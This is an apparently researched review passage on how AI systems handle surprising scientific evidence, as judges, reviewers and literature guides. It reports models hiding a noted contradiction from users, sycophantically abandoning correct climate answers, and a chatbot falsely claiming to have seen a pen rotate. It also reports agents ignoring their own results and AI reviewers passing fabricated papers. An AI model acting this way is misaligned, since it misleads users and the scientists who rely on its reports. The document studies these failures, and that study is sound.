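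The closest evidence on the elasticity of effort comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers may be learning less, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing firms or teams that adopt AI at different times, but concede that this would measure how visible contributions respond in the short run, not the elasticity in the model. Modularity may be even harder to measure because, according to Fazelpour and colleagues, it depends partly on how a field organises its work, for example through shared standards and protocols.

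The best measurements are of machines. Le used a formula with no adjustable parameters to predict the share of rare words that survived in the simple language models, and the predictions were accurate to within 0.03. The formula failed for OPT-125m, a small model already trained on a large body of text before the experiment. After ten generations of training on its own output, OPT-125m kept 59% of the rare words, while the formula predicted 33%. This is probably because each generation started again from the original model, which still held words that had dropped out of the generated text.

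## Tests of how AI systems treat new and contrary evidence

None of the feedback models measures how often an AI system gets a new finding wrong. Researchers have tested AI systems for this directly, usually with evidence they invented or altered so that they would know the right response. This makes the tests easy to score but harder to apply to the kidney laboratory, where the evidence is real. Some tests check whether a system dismisses correct claims, and others check whether it accepts wrong ones. A few measure whether it changes its belief by the right amount.

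### Dismissing correct claims

A knowledge conflict arises when a document given to a model contradicts what the model learned in training. Pasting the kidney paper into a chatbot creates one. In a 2021 experiment, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave ChatGPT and other models of the time a complete, fluent document that supported the opposite answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which compares these studies, reports that the models followed such documents 96% of the time and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

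That is encouraging for someone who has the kidney paper to hand, but less so for a patient who relies on the chatbot to search, because a search would return the paper together with textbooks that contradict it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites 2024 work in which models given several sources showed confirmation bias, favouring the ones that agreed with their training.

Newer models still mostly follow a document that contradicts their stored answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) compared versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models usually adopted the document's answer on every set of questions except one, in which the documents were obviously false. GPT and Claude kept their stored answers most often. Gemini and two open-weight models frequently noted the contradiction in their private reasoning but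 left it out of the explanation they gave the user, who would not have known that the answer was open to dispute.

These results are hard to read as evidence about dismissal because the documents in such tests are normally false, so a model that rejects every one of them gets a perfect score. GPT and Claude may have better judgement than the other models, or they may just be more stubborn, and testing them with false documents can't distinguish between these explanations.

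A model can also reject a true claim because it doesn't search for evidence. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. The version Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024. But when the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. One repeated question is weak evidence for that conclusion, and much more had appeared online by the time the Tow Center asked.

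Perplexity, an AI search company, gave Wired a different explanation for its own wrong answer, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing effort on it. A question about a surprising event looks a lot like a question about a hoax. If systems treat surprising scientific claims the same way, they would put less effort into checking the claims that most need a careful search, though nobody seems to have tested this.

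News reports in October 2026 described chatbots as biased towards the status quo. They were based on "Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice", a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. The university summarised it in *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). The paper's best-controlled tests used policy dilemmas. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. Half of the prompts presented the pause as a new proposal, and the other half presented it as an existing rule that the staffer might repeal. Across 28,800 responses, the six chatbots tested favoured a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new.

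ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) adds that two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern, and that only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering. The bias therefore seems to be shared across chatbots, which matters for whether several systems could act as one. However, advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias, and none of the dilemmas involved judging whether a scientific claim was true. In the kidney story, the nearest equivalent to these dilemmas is the funding officer's question about whether to pay for something new.

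The best evidence that a model's memory can override good data comes from AI research agents, models that write code, run analyses and report conclusions. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and the data files needed to answer them. In one altered version of the files, they removed the evidence for the correct answer. In another, they changed the data to support a different option, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell. They tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra.

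With the original files, the Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly. Without any files they still got 83% right, so they could answer most of the questions from memory. When the data supported the opposite answer, the agents followed the data in only 61% of runs and gave the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict, so there is little sign that they distrusted the data in the way a biologist might distrust data that contradict well-known biology. In only 41% of runs were the Claude agents right on the original data, responsive to the removal of the evidence, and willing to follow the reversed data.

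Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about particular genes, leaving the data otherwise unchanged. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently read the data all along, but what they remembered about the genes had interfered. Removing the names also removes other useful clues, so memory may not be the whole explanation. The reversed data were also false, like the documents in the knowledge-conflict tests, whereas a correct discovery might come with supporting detail that these files lacked.

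AI agents can ignore results that they produced themselves. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. The agents used GPT-4o from August 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, or the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b. In 68% of the runs whose reasoning the researchers analysed, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The agent changed a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of those runs.

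Those percentages sound worse than they are, partly because the 68% counts any run in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* Across the 619 tasks analysed, the rate was highest, at 82%, on routine procedures, which often involve no hypothesis to revise. It was 60% on tasks that required testing a hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, did the labelling. Science News also reports that ChatGPT predicted one end of a pen would drop when a YouTuber let go of it. He let go on live video and easily held the pen level by the other end, but ChatGPT told him, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

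Ríos-García and colleagues argue that changing the software around a model cannot fix this, because the choice of model explained far more of the variation in success than the choice of software did. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Its agents also failed to revise their beliefs explicitly when left to plan for themselves. But when a fixed protocol required them to assign a probability to every hypothesis and update it after each piece of evidence, they revised their beliefs both up and down on every task. These recorded revisions may not be correct, but a human reader can check them.

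### Accepting wrong claims

Cicek and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from published business research, asking it ten times whether the research had supported each one. Overall accuracy was 76.5% with ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and 80% with ChatGPT-5 mini in 2025. But ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support. It gave the same answer to repeated questions only about 73% of the time.

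Researchers mostly publish hypotheses that worked, so a model that usually answers yes will score well overall. A failed hypothesis in a business journal may also still be true, because the study may have been too small to detect the effect. Even so, accepting failed hypotheses is the opposite of the error in the kidney story. Business hypotheses tend to sound sensible, and ChatGPT seems to have accepted them for that reason.

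Researchers can use retracted papers to test whether a model recognizes that a claim has been withdrawn. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 prominent papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. It assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. When the researchers asked whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, about two thirds of the answers were positive. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a newer but small model, OLMo-3-7B, confidently repeating a claim that later research had invalidated.

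These models accepted wrong claims, but possibly for the same reason that a model would dismiss the kidney finding, since in both cases the correction is a small part of the written record. A famous paper has years of citations and news stories, while its retraction may have only one short notice. However, GPT-4o mini is an old and cheap model, and a chatbot that searched for the paper would have a fair chance of finding the notice.

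An AI system can accept a false claim that has no long record behind it if nothing contradicts the claim. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake papers about it online. She included obvious jokes, such as thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy. Nature reported in 2026 that several leading chatbots had still described bixonimania to users as a real condition. No textbook denied that it existed, because nobody had heard of it. The kidney finding is at a much greater disadvantage, because forty years of reviews contradict it.

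Plausible falsehoods also mislead larger models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could normally answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it received plausible contrary material. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, false documents about psychology misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least.

Models from different companies differ in which false claims they accept. Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the credibility of a pseudo-scientific theory about ethnic groups. The fast versions of Grok, which answer most users on the social network X, rated it 70 to 75, while all the other models rated it 15 to 40. All the models agreed on control questions about settled evolutionary biology. At least on this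 topic, people who used different chatbots would have received different verdicts, which counts against the idea that several systems dominate by giving the same answers.

Sycophancy can also make a model abandon a correct answer. UNESCO and University College London tested 15 models on climate science for a report presented in November 2026. The researchers challenged the models' correct answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model changed some correct answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first disagreement. Some models ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

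*UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, who wants to be able to rely on AI as "a gatekeeper of the established facts". That is sensible for climate change, but a model that rejected every objection to an established fact would also reject one from the head of the kidney laboratory. A model trained to resist bad objections therefore also has to learn to tell them from good ones.

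Sycophancy therefore counteracts dismissal only when the user objects. The patient and the journalist have no opinion about the protein and no reason to object to the first answer. Even the funding officer would have to doubt the verdict before the chatbot reconsidered it.

### Moving belief by the right amount

A good judge of evidence changes its mind a little for weak evidence and a lot for strong evidence. Decibans measure the size of the change. The number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

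Suppose claims as surprising as the kidney finding are true 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. The laboratory's result is ten times as likely if the protein causes the disease as if it does not. Decibans are ten times the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, so the result is worth 10 decibans. It raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. An equally strong independent repetition adds another 10 decibans and raises the probability to 84%. The scale is convenient because the values for independent pieces of evidence can be added, and because it separates the strength of the evidence from how much anyone believed the claim beforehand.

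Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used this scale in October to test Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built 96,000 hypotheses from published biological data, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The models estimated the probability that each hypothesis in the test was true. For some hypotheses, they gave repeated estimates as they received up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time. These results never included the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis.

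On average, every model's belief rose after supporting results, fell after contrary ones and changed little after inconclusive ones. These changes were in the right direction but too large. Qwen3 overreacted the most when it answered without reasoning first, with changes about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. For example, if a result justified a change of about 1.3 decibans, which takes a belief from 50% to 57%, a change eight times as large would be about 10 decibans, which takes it to 91%. Claude and GPT overreacted less.

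Claude and GPT also started from probabilities that were generally too low. They rated the more probable of two hypotheses higher about three quarters of the time, but overall they scored no better than a forecaster who always said 50%. Igoe and colleagues had chosen the hypotheses so that exactly half were true. Outside the test, most such pairings of a drug and a gene probably have no effect, so the models' low estimates may have been reasonable. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities somewhat but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

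Training can correct much of this. Igoe and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 for accurate probabilities, and one of the resulting models changed its beliefs by nearly the right amount. When they trained on two fields of biology and tested on a third, the model still gave probabilities on a sensible scale but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The test also used narrow claims that have no established textbook answer. It shows that models can respond to evidence when there is little established opinion for it to contradict, which is consistent with what Zhang and Li found when they hid the names of the genes.

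AI systems do worse with less structured evidence. In the UNESCO study, the best models correctly answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests how models respond when part of the evidence is withdrawn. In the simplest task, a model had to choose a candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. Every model first chose candidate B, who had priority. After that priority was withdrawn, the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time if another candidate had a higher score. If B had the highest score, they should have kept B, but they did so only 46.7% of the time. Many apparently dropped B because one reason for the choice was gone, even though B's score still supported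 it.

Park and colleagues tested ten fairly small open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Leading models would probably do much better on such an easy task. Having the models write out some reasoning first raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Training on similar examples helped more than this, and instructions to review the remaining evidence helped less.

When Zhang and Li removed the evidence for an answer, by contrast, the research agents usually gave the same answer anyway, by remembering it or ruling out the alternatives. One agent chose the gene PECAM1 even after noticing that it was missing from its data. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the difference in memory may be important. The agents had learned about the genes in training, while the models that abandoned candidate B had information about B only from the conversation. If that explains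 the results, new findings are at a disadvantage. The textbook view of the kidney protein is in the model's memory and would survive losing some of its support, but the new finding is available to the model only in a document, and doubt about one of its experiments might be enough for the model to reject it.

When a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the best answer is to say so. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions concern known facts, so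 the figures don't show whether a model would guess for or against a new claim. But such large differences between leading models suggest that developers can reduce guessing.

### Which error is more common

In most of these experiments, models accepted too much. They followed false documents, endorsed retracted research and deferred to users who were wrong. But the number of such experiments is weak evidence that models are generally too accepting, because false claims are easier to invent for a test than true discoveries. Models tended to accept a claim when someone presented it with an argument, and to rely on memory when nobody did or when the new data concerned something familiar.

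For the kidney finding, then, who asks may matter as much as which model they use. If the funding officer uploaded the whole application, a chatbot would probably give the finding weight, perhaps too much. A patient who asks only what causes the disease has a good chance of getting the textbook answer. Zhang and Li's results suggest that even the officer cannot be sure the chatbot will use the finding, because the agents in that study had the full data and still often relied on prior knowledge instead.

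None of these tests used true scientific findings that appeared after the model's training and contradicted the consensus. The event in the Maduro question was real, surprising and recent, but it was news rather than science. Some of Cicek's hypotheses were probably newer than ChatGPT-3.5's training data, but nobody had chosen them because they contradicted the consensus. The closest example is the single conversation in which Claude told John D. Cook that the Jacobian conjecture was still open.

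A proper test would be difficult because the finding has to be too recent for the model to have learned it, yet old enough for other laboratories to have confirmed it. Few surprising findings meet both conditions for a model released this year. Researchers could instead take an older open-weight model, whose knowledge stopped in, say, 2023, and ask it about surprising claims from the following years that have since held up or failed. They would need to include the failures, because otherwise a model that believed every surprising claim would get a perfect score. They would also need to ask each question with and without the original paper, since the two could easily give opposite results.

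## AI systems as referees and guides to the scientific literature

Scientists already consult AI systems when they choose what to study, review each other's papers and search the literature. A wrong answer at any of these points could lead them to dismiss or overlook the kidney finding before a patient asked a chatbot about it.

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) sorts scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle searches and summarises the literature and proposes hypotheses. A Surrogate supplies data that would be hard to collect, for example by answering a survey in place of human participants. A Quant analyses datasets that are too large or complex for people. An Arbiter judges papers and grant applications or predicts which findings will replicate. The kidney laboratory is most at risk from a bad Oracle,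 which might never mention the laboratory's paper, and a bad Arbiter, which might mark down its grant application.

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, warn that AI tools could create two monocultures in science. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions that AI tools handle well and neglect the rest. They cite a precedent from before AI. When social scientists moved their studies online, they relied more on questionnaires, which are easy to put on a website, and less on observing behaviour. In a monoculture of knowers, the standpoint built into the tools replaces the varied training and backgrounds of human scientists. Both are hard for scientists working within them to notice, because they may mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses there are. Messeri and Crockett did not measure these effects, but later studies have tested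 parts of their argument.

### An AI that rarely says no

The largest of these studies is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine, and extracted the puzzle each one addressed. They gave 26 language models only the puzzle and some background, and asked for hypotheses. The papers' own authors then rated five AI hypotheses each on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part and supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

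The models seldom proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from the scientific literature, since researchers rarely publish null results. This bias would not keep a model from proposing the kidney hypothesis, which claims that the protein has an effect, but it might keep one from proposing that a drug every kidney patient takes does nothing.

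Bao and colleagues also had three AI systems rate the hypotheses. The AI ratings bunched in the upper middle of a scale from 1 to 9, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the AI systems to use extreme scores barely changed this. The correlation between AI and human ratings did not exceed 0.35 for any quality, so the AI ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The AI systems also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the authors' hypotheses 4.36.

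These results are hard to reconcile with an AI that dismisses new ideas. A judge that finds nearly everything acceptable would have accepted the kidney hypothesis, along with most of the competing applications the funding officer had to consider. If nearly all of three hundred applications score between 6 and 7, and there is money for thirty, tiny differences between scores will decide which ones succeed, and those differences are a poor guide to what experts would think.

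The study also did not test how the same systems would treat contrary evidence, because they rated hypotheses without being shown an experiment that conflicted with forty years of reviews. A model could rate "this protein causes kidney disease" as an interesting idea and still describe it as false to a patient. The tests of belief revision suggest this is a real possibility, since models were most likely to ignore data that contradicted something they had memorized.

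The low correlation is weaker evidence against the AI judges than it looks, because experts also disagree with each other. Bao and colleagues found that two independent reviewers in conference peer review agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When AI judges compared two hypotheses directly, they matched the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time, although their choices shifted when the question was reworded. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, reaching 69% for novelty in biology. The three original judges also date from 2025, so newer models may judge better.

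The scientists also were not especially open to new ideas. How probable a hypothesis seemed affected their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as strongly as how novel it was. Senior scientists were more reluctant than junior ones to pursue a hypothesis, however highly they rated it. Some of the reluctance may be because everyone knew the hypotheses came from AI. The models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own, so human choices may be partly responsible if unusual ideas go unexplored.

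### AI reviews of scientific papers

AI verdicts enter science more directly through peer review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. A detection program had labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. The program detects AI-written text but cannot identify who formed the opinion. ICLR allowed reviewers to write with language models, so some of these reviewers may have read the paper carefully and asked a chatbot to write up their notes.

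Baumann and colleagues measured how alike the reviews were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then comparing the lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. For reviews of different papers, the average similarity was 0.486 among AI reviews and 0.467 among the rest. This small difference was larger in a controlled test on 60 papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, against 0.811 for two human reviews, and GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.646, against 0.470 for human reviews. Stock phrases explain some of this. Claude used the words "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. But the gap between AI and human reviews of the same paper widened when Baumann and colleagues compared only the criticisms and questions.

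Two good reviewers should both notice a serious mistake, so similar reviews are not necessarily bad. The AI reviewers' scores are more worrying, because they correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, and were much higher on average. Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better. They would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for AI scores. However, this comparison favours the humans, because the people who made the decisions had read the human scores.

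*PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 machine learning papers. Some systems matched or beat the humans at particular tasks, such as finding critical flaws, but only the human scores differed between accepted and rejected papers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking experts to judge each criticism separately. A group of 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The table gives averages per paper.

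| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but more of their criticisms were worth having. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column is statistically significant. The AI reviewers may have benefited from being limited to five points per paper, since the average human review contained nearly nine and probably included more trivial ones.

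AI reviewers can also make correct criticisms that human reviewers miss. About 26% of their criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and experts judged 82% of these to be correct. But pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. A panel therefore loses little variety when an AI replaces one human reviewer, but a lot when AIs replace all of them. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that the humans raised.

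Extra reviewers protect a surprising paper less if they share blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers often misunderstood the methods of a particular subfield or exaggerated minor problems. If three AI reviewers misunderstood the kidney laboratory's method in the same way, the editor could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The study cannot show how often that would happen, because it covers only papers that journals later published.

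AI reviewers seem to score papers more generously than their written criticisms would suggest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about the papers' integrity but still gave them passing scores.

Conferences have had some success with more limited uses. The AI conference AAAI added an AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 main-track submissions in 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought AI reviews should complement human ones. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on the human reviewers' drafts without judging the papers, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

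### Prestige, wording and novelty

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI referees on a sample of ICLR 2025 submissions, changing one feature at a time. The referees favoured prestigious institutions over unknown ones, penalised cautious writing, and were swayed by confident author replies that contained no evidence. A heavily caveated report of one experiment from an obscure kidney laboratory would be marked down for both its origin and its caution. Human referees favour prestige too, and the usual remedy of hiding the authors' names should work for both.

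When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers to please AI reviewers, scores rose by 0.45 points on average without any improvement in the science. The papers also became more alike.

AI verdicts on novelty can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) took ICLR 2026 submissions that human reviewers had clearly praised or faulted for originality, and asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to compare them in pairs. One version of the prompt stated that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, without revealing which. Changes this small could alter a model's verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. The same change helped one model and hurt another. Ties counted as errors, so some of the lost accuracy may come from new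 ties rather than reversed verdicts. Having the models search for related papers and reason for longer helped little.

The models had some ability at the task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.8 on a measure where 1 is perfect when it judged one idea at a time with the standard prompt. But the test used only the clearest cases, and most real submissions are less clear-cut.

Such instability makes it less likely that one idea would lose everywhere, since researchers who ask in their own words will get different answers. But if a funding body uses the same prompt and model for every application, an arbitrary choice of wording affects every applicant.

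The most direct evidence on funding is Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, which Liu, Wang and colleagues describe. Human assessors were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel. Novelty did not improve a proposal's chances with GPT-4o, which is an old model, but the result does not show that GPT-4o penalised novelty.

Authors may also adapt their work to what AI reviewers score highly. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a community in which authors choose between exploratory research and safe papers designed for acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. Superficial reviews give authors more reason to write safe papers. As these low-effort papers multiply, careful reviewing becomes more burdensome, so more reviewers choose superficial assessment.

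Suppose authors do better by writing safe papers once 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once 30% of authors write safe papers. If both shares start at 50%, both will climb towards 100%. A reform that only cuts superficial reviews to 45% will fail, because both shares remain above their thresholds. If a temporary reform pushes both shares below their thresholds, its effects will last, because careful reviewing and exploratory research will then reinforce each other. These percentages are only an example, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the model shows how a community could remain stuck with safe papers and superficial reviews even though nobody chose that worse state.

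### Searching the literature

AI can be much better at finding relevant papers than an ordinary keyword search. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that reads a whole paper, writes its own search queries and follows citations from one paper to the next. The system found roughly ten times as much of the relevant literature as keyword searches did.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools against a 102-article review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to north-western Europe. These tools also did well, finding most or all of the most important articles. They found recent articles more often than old ones, which favours new findings, but publishers' restrictions blocked their access to some of the literature.

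*TaxoBench* (2026) is less encouraging. The best AI research agent in its main test found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited in survey articles, and the best in a retest with newer agents found 25%. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* points out that authors also cite work for reasons other than its relevance, so some of the missing papers may not matter much.

AI systems tend to suggest famous papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the median citation count of the genuine references ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, while the typical paper in the four fields tested had 50 to 100 citations. That comparison exaggerates the bias, because human authors also cite well-known papers more than typical ones.

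In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison. They removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to write replacements with the same number of references. The papers the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the original references. The gap was much smaller for critical citations, where two models chose papers with fewer citations than the originals.

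For those critical citations, however, the models picked papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones the authors chose. Human authors tend to cite recent, lesser-known work when they disagree. The models also wrote fewer critical sentences. Only 35% to 51% of the sentences in which the authors had criticised or contrasted earlier work stayed critical or contrasting in the models' versions, and 13% to 31% became supportive. Web search barely changed GPT-5.1's milder tone. A review written this way might cite the textbook on kidney disease approvingly and leave out the paper that contradicts it.

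Some of the preference for famous papers may come from the method. Liu, Chen and colleagues had to leave out the many model-generated references that they could not match to a real paper. A model is more likely to reproduce a famous title correctly, so the remaining references probably overstate how often the models cite famous work. The models also had an advantage over the human authors, who cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases. The models cited those people in fewer than 2%, which could benefit an obscure laboratory with few connections in the field.

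Earlier experiments also found a preference for well-known papers, but their findings on the age of papers differed. According to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), AI reference lists favoured highly cited papers, prestigious journals and incremental rather than disruptive research, but also more recent work. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), a model wrote one review from papers it had selected and another from papers that researchers had selected. The review based on the model's own selection was mainstream and politically neutral. The experiment covered only one topic and the researchers assessed the results themselves, but it illustrates the general problem that a reader cannot tell from a review which papers it left out.

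Scientists who use language models do not necessarily cite the kinds of work that models chose on their own in the masked-sentence experiment. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scientists who adopted language models for drafting cited more varied work, including books and younger, less-cited papers. They also published 24% to 89% more, depending on their field and background. Their citations may be more varied because they use AI search to find unfamiliar papers and then choose among them, or because early adopters already read more widely. The study cannot establish that AI caused either difference.

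### Individual success and narrower topics

The same difficulty in establishing cause affects the best-known evidence that AI narrows science. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample.

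Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers. This makes it less likely that AI users were simply more successful to begin with, but it does not rule out differences in ambition, funding or choice of topic.

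To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers from the same field, and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch lay from the batch's centre. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. A single unusual paper can determine the distance for a batch, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which tracks how evenly papers are spread across topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

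The paper's abstract states that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%, a figure that comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers make up under 1% of all papers, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Adding a narrow group of papers to the literature removes no topics from it unless they replace broader papers. That could happen as more scientists adopt AI for the career rewards, which is a reason to keep measuring the range of topics.

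The direction of causation is also uncertain. AI methods need plenty of data, and Hao and colleagues found that data availability was the main factor linked to where scientists used AI. AI may draw scientists towards data-rich topics, or scientists already working on those topics may be the ones who find it useful. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

Most of the AI in this dataset also gave no verdicts on scientific claims. Scientists used common methods, such as support vector machines and neural networks for recognising images, to analyse their own data. Messeri and Crockett call such systems Quants, and the results support their worry about a monoculture of knowing. But the results provide little evidence about whether scientists defer to an AI's opinion. The mechanism differs from the one in the landscape simulation, where variety fell because an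 AI gave everyone the same advice.

Bao and colleagues looked for more recent changes in 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose in both fields after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In medicine, the range of topics briefly widened and then narrowed. Neither trend proves that language models were responsible, and medical researchers also changed what they studied as the pandemic faded. Bao and colleagues had a language model polish 100,000 older abstracts, and the share of null statements stayed the same, so polishing alone does not seem to be the cause of the rise.

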